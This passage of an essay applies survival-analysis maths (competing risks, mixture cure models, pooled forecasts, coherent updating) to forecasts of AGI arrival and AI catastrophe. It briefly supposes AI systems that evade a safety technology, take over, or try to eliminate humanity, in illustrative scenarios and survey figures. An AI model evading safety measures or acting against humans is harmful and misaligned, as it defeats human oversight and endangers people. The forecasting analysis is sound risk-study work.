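The last term makes the dates dependent. If the second cause disappeared, the probability of dying from the first by time 10 would be 1 − exp(−1) = 63%. While both causes operate, the cause-specific hazard of the first is 0.1 + 0.02t, which gives a cumulative hazard of 1 + 1 = 2 by time 10. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore predict 1 − exp(−2) = 86% for the case without the second cause, even though the model would fit the recorded deaths perfectly. Tsiatis warned researchers not to treat a good fit as evidence of independence.

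*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the separate distributions can be recovered using measured characteristics of each individual. One such approach assumes that some characteristics affect one cause but not the others. Rodríguez objects that this assumption cannot be tested.

Even if we could record the date and cause of each catastrophe in a thousand futures, we could not calculate from those records alone how many lives solving AI safety would save. We would also need a view about what connects the risks, such as reckless governments, arms races or weak institutions.

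How people remove a risk also matters. Critics of Bernoulli's method objected that it assumes the other dangers stay the same when one disappears. Putter and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable for machine parts but is rarely true for people. Stopping AI development might leave humanity without tools that would have helped against pandemics. Cappelen and colleagues note that sophisticated AI may lower the risk from other causes while raising the risk from AI itself.

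They also describe how preventing a small disaster could make a large one more likely. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans stronger AI, and in 2040 a system that can evade the technology destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any particular accident may barely affect the chance of a ban. But if preventing accidents halved the hazard of lasting safety in the two-outcome model, from 10% to 5% a year, and left the hazard of catastrophe unchanged, the eventual probability of catastrophe would rise from 33% to 50%. The hazard of catastrophe would also have to halve to keep that probability at 33%.

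## From the arrival of advanced AI to catastrophe

Most forecasters start from two separate beliefs rather than a hazard rate for catastrophe. One is about when advanced AI will arrive, and the other is about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Turning these into a forecast of when a catastrophe might happen requires three inputs, with time again measured in years from today.

- f(a) is the arrival density. The probability that the AI arrives in a short stretch of time da at time a is f(a)da, and the total over all time is the probability that it ever arrives.
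- p(a) is the probability that AI arriving at time a eventually causes a catastrophe.
- G(d) is the probability that the catastrophe, if one is coming, happens within d years of arrival.

For a catastrophe to happen by time t, the AI has to arrive at some earlier time a, it has to be dangerous enough to cause one, and the catastrophe has to follow within the remaining t − a years. Multiplying the three probabilities and adding up over all arrival times gives

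P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(a) × p(a) × G(t − a) da.

The table applies this to the AGI forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, whose medians imply a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. It uses two invented sets of risks and assumes that any catastrophe follows AGI almost immediately, so G is 1.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Catastrophe by the end of the period, risk always 10% | Risk if it falls with later arrival | Catastrophe by the end of the period, falling risk |
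|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.20 × 20% = 4% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | 4% | 10% | 4% + 0.20 × 10% = 6% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | 6% | 5% | 6% + 0.20 × 5% = 7% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | 8% | 2% | 7% + 0.20 × 2% = 7.4% |

The totals for 2100 are close, but more than half of the total comes before 2039 if the risk falls, compared with a quarter if it is fixed. If AGI eventually arrives in the 20% of scenarios where it has not arrived by 2100, a fixed risk adds 2 percentage points to the total, while a falling risk that stays at 2% adds only 0.4. The probability of never is therefore between 90% and 92% with a fixed risk and between 92.2% and 92.6% with a falling one.

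### What two headline numbers leave out

Suppose the second forecaster publishes only an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and the average risk if it arrives, which is 7.4/80 = 9.25%. Multiplying the two gives the right answer for 2100, but applying the same average risk to 2039 gives 0.20 × 9.25% = 1.9%, less than half the true 4%.

The forecaster also can't tell from the two numbers how to respond to news about timing. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2100 stays at 80%, but the chance by 2039 rises to 50%, with 65% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The falling risks then give 10% + 1.5% + 0.5% + 0.1% = 12.1%. Someone with only the two headline numbers would see no reason to change the original 7.4%.

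A later arrival may be safer partly because safety research accumulates. In the takeoff scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at all later levels of capability by exp(−1.03), or about 0.357. If the extra year came before the takeoff began, the cumulative hazard would drop from 1.386 to 0.495 and the chance of catastrophe would drop to 39%. Gan also lets the value of research depend on how capable AI already is, so researchers may learn less from a year of studying weak models than from a year of studying strong ones, and a ten-year delay in arrival wouldn't necessarily add ten years of equally useful research.

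*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the same idea more starkly. Its probability of safe AGI is close to zero if developers deploy AGI immediately and approaches 100% as the time for safety research grows. One risk curve with these limits is exp(−λa), where λ is the speed of safety learning. If AGI arrives at a constant hazard r, the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe is

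∫ r × exp(−ra) × exp(−λa) da = r/(r + λ).

This is the race between catastrophe and lasting safety from the previous section, with the arrival of AGI in place of catastrophe. With r = 5% a year and λ = 10%, the overall risk is one third. The average wait for AGI is 20 years, and the risk at that date is exp(−2) = 13.5%. Multiplying a 100% chance of arrival by the risk at the average date would give well under half of the correct figure, because early arrivals carry most of the danger.

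The risk need not fall with time. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries that a badly designed pause could leave a stock of unused computing power that makes later progress more abrupt, or hand the lead to countries that didn't pause. The survey evidence is also hard to interpret. The LEAP experts' median risk by 2100 was five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow, but dangerous AI may also have less time to arrive before 2100 in the slow world, so some of the gap reflects when AI arrives rather than the risk once it is here. Separating the two requires asking about the risk for each arrival date, or at least using conditional forecasts like those from the institute's 2022 tournament, which can also be checked for consistency.

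### A delay before the catastrophe

A long gap between the arrival of AGI and catastrophe delays the risk without changing the eventual probability. If the gap is exactly ten years, a catastrophe by 2050 requires AGI by 2040. Linear interpolation gives a 20% + 20%/11 = 21.8% chance of that, so a fixed 10% risk gives a 2.2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, compared with 4% if there were no gap.

| Delay | By 2050, fixed / falling risk | By 2065 | By 2100 |
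|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 6.0% | 6.0% / 7.0% | 8.0% / 7.4% |
| 10 years | 2.2% / 4.2% | 4.7% / 6.3% | 7.4% / 7.3% |
| 50 years | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 4.0% / 6.0% |

With a 50-year delay, a forecast ending in 2065 would show no danger, even though the eventual probability would be the same as in the first row. The delay also reverses which forecaster looks more worried about the period up to 2100, because only AGI that arrives by 2050 can cause a catastrophe by then.

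A delay also gives people time to act. If they could end the danger at a hazard of 10% a year during a ten-year gap, exp(−1) ≈ 37% of the catastrophes would still happen, and the fixed-risk total would drop from 8% to 2.9%. This adjustment is right only if p(a) means the risk without intervention. If a forecaster's 10% already allows for intervention, the adjustment counts it twice. Some published figures also combine the risk with the delay. Paul Christiano's older guess, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, corresponds to p × G(10), so his p could be 20% or higher.

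### Scott Alexander's stages

The delay between arrival and catastrophe depends on how each is defined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines. They include the development of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover and the death of everyone.

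In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander gives separate quantiles for several of these steps. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs.

| Stage | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| From AGI to AI actually doing half of knowledge work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | not given |
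| From AGI to AI obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| From AGI to AI that could advance technology by a century in a year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| From AGI to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

All four gaps start at AGI, so they overlap, and adding them together would count the same time more than once. Alexander defines the point of no return as the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. Reaching it probably takes some mixture of very capable AI and widespread use. Alexander calls the last row a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine the others.

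The medians for the two stages, 2034 and ten years, add up to a median of 2044 for the point of no return only if a later AGI always comes with a longer gap. If the stages are independent, the chance of reaching that point by 2045 is only about 35%. Our calculation below splits the arrival dates into quarters, places each at the middle of its period and interpolates between Alexander's figures for the gap.

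| AGI arrives | Years left until 2045 | Chance that the gap is shorter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 18 | 50% + 25% × 8/40 = 55% | 0.25 × 55% = 13.8% |
| 2027 to 2034 | 14.5 | 50% + 25% × 4.5/40 = 52.8% | 0.25 × 52.8% = 13.2% |
| 2034 to 2045 | 5.5 | 25% + 25% × 2.5/7 = 33.9% | 0.25 × 33.9% = 8.5% |
| After 2045 | none | 0% | 0% |

The difference is larger for earlier dates. If the stages move together, the chance of passing the point of no return by 2030 is 25%, based on AGI by 2027 and a gap of at most three years. If they are independent, the chance is about 6.3% (0.25 × 0.25) for AGI by 2027, plus 1.3% for AGI between 2027 and 2030, or 7.6% in total. The truth is probably in between. Alexander expects some of the obstacles that could delay AGI, such as shortages of computing power, to slow the later stages too.

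Alexander then gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If the stages are independent, the chance that this has happened by 2045 is 35% × 20% = 7%. He would put the risk at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage. Much of his optimism comes from the hope that AI will be able to solve alignment before it is able to cross the point of no return.

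If that is the main hope, the risk should depend on the length of the gap as well as the date of arrival. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30% when the gap is under ten years and 10% when it is longer, which keeps the average at 20%. Nearly all the crossings by 2045 have short gaps (33.5 of the 35.5 percentage points), so the chance that hostile AI has passed the point of no return by then rises from 7% to about 10%.

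The 20% covers only the elimination of humanity by the first such AIs. If that doesn't happen, Alexander sees a further 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, for instance because the AIs serve a regime with abhorrent values. Including these outcomes adds 0.80 × 30% = 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%.

The dates assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, although Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He still keeps his estimate at roughly 20%, rather than multiplying it by the 60% chance of no pause to get 12%. That multiplication would be right only if a pause removed the danger completely and were equally likely in safe and dangerous futures. He argues that a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and that pauses are more likely in futures that were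 already safer, such as those with slow progress and early warnings.

### Arrival dates from ignorance

The two-stage formula takes the arrival curve as given. One way to estimate that curve ignores how AI works and how fast it is improving. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has heard only how much time, labour and computing power the field has used, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by a certain year.

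Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By 2020, after 64 failures, this was 1/66. The probability of no AGI in the following 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 20%.

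The trouble is that the same rule gave AGI a 50% chance in the very first year of research and 91% within ten. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen by judgement. The chance of success in the next year becomes

1/(N + n/v),

where v, the number of "virtual successes," controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts from 1/100. After 100 failures, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

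To choose N, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies took and how often inventions have transformed work, among other comparisons. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on an initial yearly chance of 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With N = 300 and v = 1, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. The probability of no AGI by 2036 is then 363/364 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by then. This chance is low almost entirely because of the initial judgement.

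This curve also makes AGI certain eventually. With v = 1, the probability of no AGI after n years is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), which falls very slowly to zero. Davidson therefore added a separate probability that AGI is impossible, as in a mixture cure model, and updated it as years passed without AGI. An initial 20% becomes 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 299/363) = 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it would have reached 67%, because 64 years without AGI would then have been very unlikely if AGI were possible. Davidson thought this change was implausibly large and counted it against high first-trial probabilities.

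Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the most computing power used to develop an AI system, instead of a year. These inputs were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. Combining all three definitions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 were 5% and 35%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the method's central estimates as running from the mid-21st century to the 2030s. That is much earlier than Davidson's summary supports, since even his high estimate doesn't reach 50% this century.

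Economists used a similar method in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which models AI's arrival as a series of breakthroughs. Each month has some chance of a breakthrough, and the difficulty of the breakthroughs is uncertain. To keep the calculation manageable, the model stops after 60 years and assigns all the remaining probability to "never." That probability is too high because it includes cases where AI arrives later.

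### Arrival dates from trends

Davidson's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI was to AGI, and the newest forecasts are based almost entirely on such evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated several measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In November 2026 they forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

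That range corresponds to a hazard of between −ln(0.65)/1.14 = 38% and −ln(0.35)/1.14 = 92% a year over the 1.14 years to the end of 2027. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, it would have a 4.6% chance of arriving by 2036, which is a hazard of −ln(0.954)/11 = 0.43% a year. The new hazard is roughly 90 to 210 times the old one, though the definitions of AGI are not identical. With even odds of arrival before 2028 and the invented 20% risk for early arrivals, the two-stage formula gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from arrivals in those fourteen months alone.

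Other forecasts are later, but still far sooner than Davidson's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. People who took the trends seriously have also forecast recent progress more accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin.

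Mowshowitz thinks Lifland and colleagues go a little too far, and puts the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, while people who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt the next stage. An AI that is excellent at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and the report has no evidence on whether it would. On this view, METR's finding should bring forward the forecast date of the first stage but leave the forecast time between the first stage and the second unchanged. Lifland and colleagues treat the two stages as parts of one accelerating process, so the finding changes both forecasts.

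## Disagreement between forecasters and the passing of time

Averaging the probability distributions of forecasters who disagree gives a single pooled forecast. This changes the shape of the hazard as well as its level. Suppose one forecaster expects a constant hazard of 20% a year and another a constant 0.2%, and we average their probabilities with equal weight. The pooled hazard starts at (20% + 0.2%)/2 = 10.1% a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, it is about 2.6% a year, although neither forecaster expects any decline.

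The pooled hazard drops because the forecasters' weights change. The first forecaster gave ten years without a catastrophe a probability of exp(−2) = 13.5%, and the second gave them exp(−0.02) = 98.0%. After those ten years, the first forecaster's weight falls from 50% to 0.135/(0.135 + 0.980) = 12.1%, and the pooled hazard is 0.121 × 20% + 0.879 × 0.2% = 2.6%.

Both forecasters think catastrophe is certain eventually, but their pooled probability of catastrophe is 44% by year 10 and only 55% by year 50. A reader who saw the curve only up to year 50 could easily mistake it for a mixture cure model with a never share of almost half.

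### How mixing makes a hazard fall

The idea is best known from demography. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for people who differ in how long they are likely to live. The frailest tend to die first, so the survivors are hardier than the original group, and the group's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk of death. Standard life tables therefore underestimate how fast individuals age. Engineers had the basic result earlier. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with showing in 1963 that a mixture of constant hazards has a falling hazard.

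Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected examples in which a population's overall hazard is a misleading guide to the individuals in it. The longer released prisoners stay out of trouble, the less likely they are to reoffend. This could be because each of them gradually reforms, or because some had reformed by the day of release and the rest never will, with a constant hazard in each group. In one of the paper's charts, 80% of a population has a hazard of 6% and the rest 1%, so the overall hazard starts at 5% and falls towards 1%.

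At any moment, the slope of the pooled hazard equals the average slope of the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards, both computed with the current weights. Our two forecasters' hazards are each 9.9 percentage points from their average, so the variance is 0.099² = 0.0098, and the pooled hazard initially falls by about one percentage point a year. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) describes a case where one hazard is constant and the other rises from zero. The pooled hazard still falls at first, because the rising hazard has hardly begun to rise while the variance is already large.

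Disagreement can also produce a time of perils, in which the pooled hazard rises and then falls, even if no forecaster expects one. Suppose one forecaster holds the rising hazard of 0.21% × t from the earlier table and another is sure that catastrophe will never happen. Their pooled hazard climbs to 1.8% a year around year 27 and then drops to 0.7% by year 50. Vaupel and Yashin use the same kind of mixture to explain why divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage. If some couples are immune to divorce and the rest face a steadily increasing risk, the overall rate can peak without a "seven-year itch" in any couple's own risk.

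The arithmetic is the same for one person who can't decide between a hazard of 20% and one of 0.2%. That person should expect to be less worried after ten years without a catastrophe. Those years lower the person's estimate of the danger, not the danger itself, as in a mixture cure model. Davidson's yearly chance of AGI falls for the same reason.

### AI agents' failures

Researchers who test AI agents ran into this problem in 2026. METR measures how agents' success rates drop on tasks that take humans longer. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant chance of failure per minute fits the data about as well as METR's curve. Ord warned in a footnote that combining tasks with different failure rates would make the hazard appear to decline. Later analyses found a declining hazard, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents become less likely to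 fail as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves of this kind cannot support that conclusion. Many of them can be explained equally well by a hazard that is constant within every task but differs between tasks, or even by one that rises within every task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards of different sizes, the usual fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, although a value below 1 would normally indicate a falling hazard.

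Running each task twice can separate the explanations. If hazards are constant within tasks and difficulty doesn't depend on length, two runs of a ten-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a twenty-minute task. If the hazard falls within tasks, both runs should succeed less often than that. But the test also works only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao gave 100 arithmetic problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times each. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

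We can observe the next ten years only once, so a decade without a catastrophe can't show whether the danger fell or was low all along. It is easier to find out why the hazard declines in a pooled forecast, because the publisher has the individual forecasts and can check whether the hazard declines in any of them.

### Averaging probabilities, log-odds or hazards

Some analysts pool forecasts by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. They convert each probability P to ln(P/(1 − P)), take the mean and convert back. Another method is to average the hazards themselves. The table applies all three methods to the forecasters with hazards of 20% and 0.2%. For the log-odds method, we pooled their probabilities of catastrophe by each date and calculated the hazard from the resulting curve.

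| Pooled forecast | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Average of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year today | 10.1% | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Hazard after 10 quiet years | 2.6% | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| Hazard after 30 quiet years | 0.25% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Catastrophe by year 10 | 44% | 26% | 64% |
| Catastrophe by year 50 | 55% | 98% | 99% |

So averaging log-odds makes the hazard rise almost fivefold in thirty years, although again neither forecaster expects it to change. In the early years, the second forecaster's tiny probabilities pull the average down. By year 50, the first forecaster is 99.995% sure that the catastrophe has happened, and a probability that close to 1 has a large influence on an average of log-odds.

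The combined probability of never also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities gives the arithmetic mean of their probabilities of never, while averaging their hazards gives the geometric mean, because it averages their total cumulative hazards.

| Never shares of two forecasters | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Average of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
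| 95% and 20% | 57.5% | 68.5% | 43.6% |
| 80% and 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% and 20% | 60% | 100% | 44.7% |

When forecasts are pooled using log-odds or hazards, a single forecaster who gives "never" zero probability reduces its pooled probability to zero, however many others disagree. This matters for surveys in which analysts have fitted everyone's answers with curves that must reach 100%. With log-odds, a single forecaster who is certain of "never" likewise raises its pooled probability to 100%.

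Averaging probabilities is the natural choice for someone who thinks that one of the forecasters is right but doesn't know which, but it has a drawback when a survey is repeated. Suppose the organisers ask the same two people again after ten years without a catastrophe, and neither has changed their mind about the hazard. An equal-weight average would again give a 44% chance of catastrophe within the next ten years. However, the first survey implied only a 12% chance for that second decade if no catastrophe happened in the first, since 1 − 0.490/0.558 = 12%. To stay consistent with the first survey, the organisers would have to lower the first forecaster's weight from 50% to 12%. Averaging hazards avoids this inconsistency, because each hazard already assumes that no catastrophe has happened so far, but it doesn't use the decade without a catastrophe as evidence about which forecaster is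 right.

### A letter that may not be in the desk

Reweighting after quiet years is an application of Bayes' rule, and people find it surprisingly hard. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave students a problem about a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. The students had to imagine opening drawers one by one and finding them empty, then judge the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that it is in the next drawer.

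We can imagine ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them desk drawers and two somewhere else. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain, and four of these are drawers. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 8/10 to 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/6.

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
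|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

None of the 61 students got the numbers right, and only 12 saw that the first probability falls while the second rises. Two thirds of the answers held one of the two probabilities fixed. Many students treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk, and some misapplied the rule that past coin tosses don't affect later ones. When Falk and colleagues showed a new group a drawing of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of the group answered correctly. But none of that group could then solve the same puzzle when it was about waiting for a bus that might not be running.

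The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises only because the searcher is running out of drawers. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. After four failures, the chance that her letter is in the desk is 70%, and the chance that she finds it on the next try has dropped from 10% to 8.8%. Her search has a constant hazard if the letter is there, so both chances fall with each failed try.

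Forecasts of catastrophe can follow either pattern. Suppose two people both put the probability of never at 60%. One expects a hazard of 10% a year if catastrophe is coming. The other spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the next twenty years, perhaps because they think the transition to advanced AI will be over by then.

| Quiet years so far | Constant hazard: never share | Constant hazard: chance in the next year | Twenty-year window: never share | Twenty-year window: chance in the next year |
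|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 3.8% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.9% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 19 | 91% | 0.9% | 97% | 3.2% |

The 80% comes from 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40 × exp(−1)) = 0.60/0.747. The odds of "never" start at 1.5 to 1, and ten years without a catastrophe multiply them by exp(1) = 2.72, which gives 4.1 to 1. The person with the twenty-year window becomes steadily more confident that catastrophe will never happen and also more worried about the coming year. Bayes' rule requires both changes, though together they can sound like a refusal to learn from failed predictions. *hope function* makes the same point about people who check each year whether anyone has built AI, and about those who scoff at old technology forecasts.

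### Which drifts are coherent

A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard should always place the event equally far off, though critics of AI forecasts sometimes complain that it is always twenty years away. Ord points out that a half-life is the median remaining time from any moment, however long one has already waited. With a hazard of ln(2)/20 ≈ 3.5% a year, a forecaster's median is 2046 in 2026 and, if the event has not happened by 2036, moves to 2056.

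The probability of catastrophe by a fixed date changes as time passes, but today's probability is already the average of its possible later values. This forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe by 2046 at 50% today. There is a 29.3% chance that it will have happened by 2036, which would make the probability 100%. Otherwise, the probability in 2036 will be 29.3%, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining ten years. This second case has a 70.7% chance, so the average is 0.293 + 0.707 × 0.293 = 50%.

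A critic can still argue that 3.5% is the wrong rate. At that rate, there would be only a one-in-eight chance of sixty years without a catastrophe, so anyone who had been unsure of the rate should have lowered their estimate after such a period. For such a person, the median date should move later by more than a year per year, sometimes by far more. For example, averaging the probabilities from annual hazards of 20% and 0.2% gives a median 17 years away. After ten years without a catastrophe, the median is 282 years away.

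The expected value of a future probability must equal today's probability. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and Pruss (2023) uses it to show that a Bayesian can't be certain that a probability will be higher at the next update. Pruss also describes a puzzle by Alan Hájek that seems to break this rule. A cable technician will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and morning and afternoon are equally likely. Some time after 8 is certain to pass before the technician comes, and this makes the afternoon more likely. But nobody can name in advance a moment when the afternoon will have become more likely. At 10 a.m., there is a one-in-four chance that the technician has already come, in which case the probability of the afternoon is zero. If not, it is two thirds, so the expected value is still 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

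The rule restricts the average change, but a rise can still be more likely than a fall. Carlsmith (2023), writing about becoming more worried about AI, gives the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill everyone on board. A sign will appear after one mile only if there is no waterfall. The risk of death is 8% now and will probably rise to 10%, when no sign appears. This is coherent because there is also a 20% chance that it drops to zero. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will most likely go well is in a similar position. They should expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI approaches, and then less worried if the danger turns out to be small.

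If a forecaster expects future evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, their current estimate is wrong. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the next AI model will be frighteningly capable. You would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If you say 10% because the model doesn't exist yet, you already expect to raise your estimate. Carlsmith admits to making this kind of mistake. Carlsmith's earlier report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of the relevant AI systems, which implied a risk of about 8% once such systems existed. But Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when facing them.

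The rule also limits how likely a small probability is to rise far. If you now give catastrophe a 2% probability and update coherently, your chance of ever reaching 10% is at most one in five, because a one-in-five chance of 10% already accounts for the whole 2%. Likewise, people who are almost certain of doom are unlikely to become much less certain if they update coherently.

### Testing a series of forecasts

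Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Among over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% too high on average.

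A forecast that starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its squared changes should add up to 0.09 on average by the time the question is settled. Someone who goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10%, up to 25% and back to 10% has a movement of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.065. That is 72% of the expected lifetime total, yet their uncertainty is the same as when they started. This much movement is suspicious, but a single series proves little. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take over thirty settled questions that start at 10%. There is only one AI catastrophe to forecast, and forecasters react to the same news, so their forecasts can't be treated as independent.

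A coherent forecast may move often or hardly at all, depending on how much of the evidence the forecaster expects to see in advance. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that a probability starting at 50% and moving in steps of one percentage point needs an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would mean almost five steps a week. A commenter replied with the example of a forecaster who spreads a 50% risk evenly over ten years and expects no evidence except the catastrophe itself. In weeks without a catastrophe, this forecaster's probability falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average.

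Another test checks whether revisions tend to continue in the same direction. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) argued that earlier revisions of an efficient forecast shouldn't help predict later ones. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, the revisions were positively correlated, which suggests that forecasters took in news too slowly. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pooled several events to strengthen the test when each event has only a few forecasts.

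A coherent forecaster of catastrophe can fail this test. In the half-life example, the probability of catastrophe by 2046 falls with every year that passes without one, so all the recorded revisions are downward. The large upward revision that would balance them happens only when a catastrophe occurs.

Expected dates are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that if we don't know how uncertain a forecaster was, any series of expected values, however volatile, could have come from a coherent forecaster. A small change in the chance of a very late date can move the expected date by decades. If the probability of never is above zero, it isn't finite, so forecasters can only give an expected date conditional on the catastrophe happening.

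### What quiet years prove

Years without an event are strong evidence against a high hazard but do little to distinguish between low ones. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon made this point about the arrival of AI, in a passage reprinted in the online edition of Falk and colleagues. If each year had a 10% chance of producing AI, 56 years without it would have had a probability of 0.3%. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability would have been 57%, and if it were one in a million, almost 100%. The 56 years therefore nearly rule out the 10% rate, but they favour the one-in-a-million rate over the 1% rate by less than two to one.

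A single year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that one will never happen. Suppose that if a catastrophe is ever going to happen, its hazard is 1% a year. A quiet year then multiplies the odds of "never" by only 1.01. People tend to exaggerate evidence this weak. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in experiments and in market prices.

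Years without a catastrophe are no evidence of safety if the danger begins only with systems nobody has built. Suppose the forecaster with a never share of 60% and a hazard of 10% a year otherwise thinks the hazard starts when AGI arrives. If AGI has still not arrived after ten years, the quiet decade gives no reason to think AGI safe. If AGI arrived in year 8, only two of the ten years count. The odds of "never" then rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.2) = 1.83, and the never share rises from 60% to 65%, instead of the 80% it would reach if all ten years counted. The absence of AGI may still make catastrophe less likely, but only by making it less likely that AGI will ever arrive.

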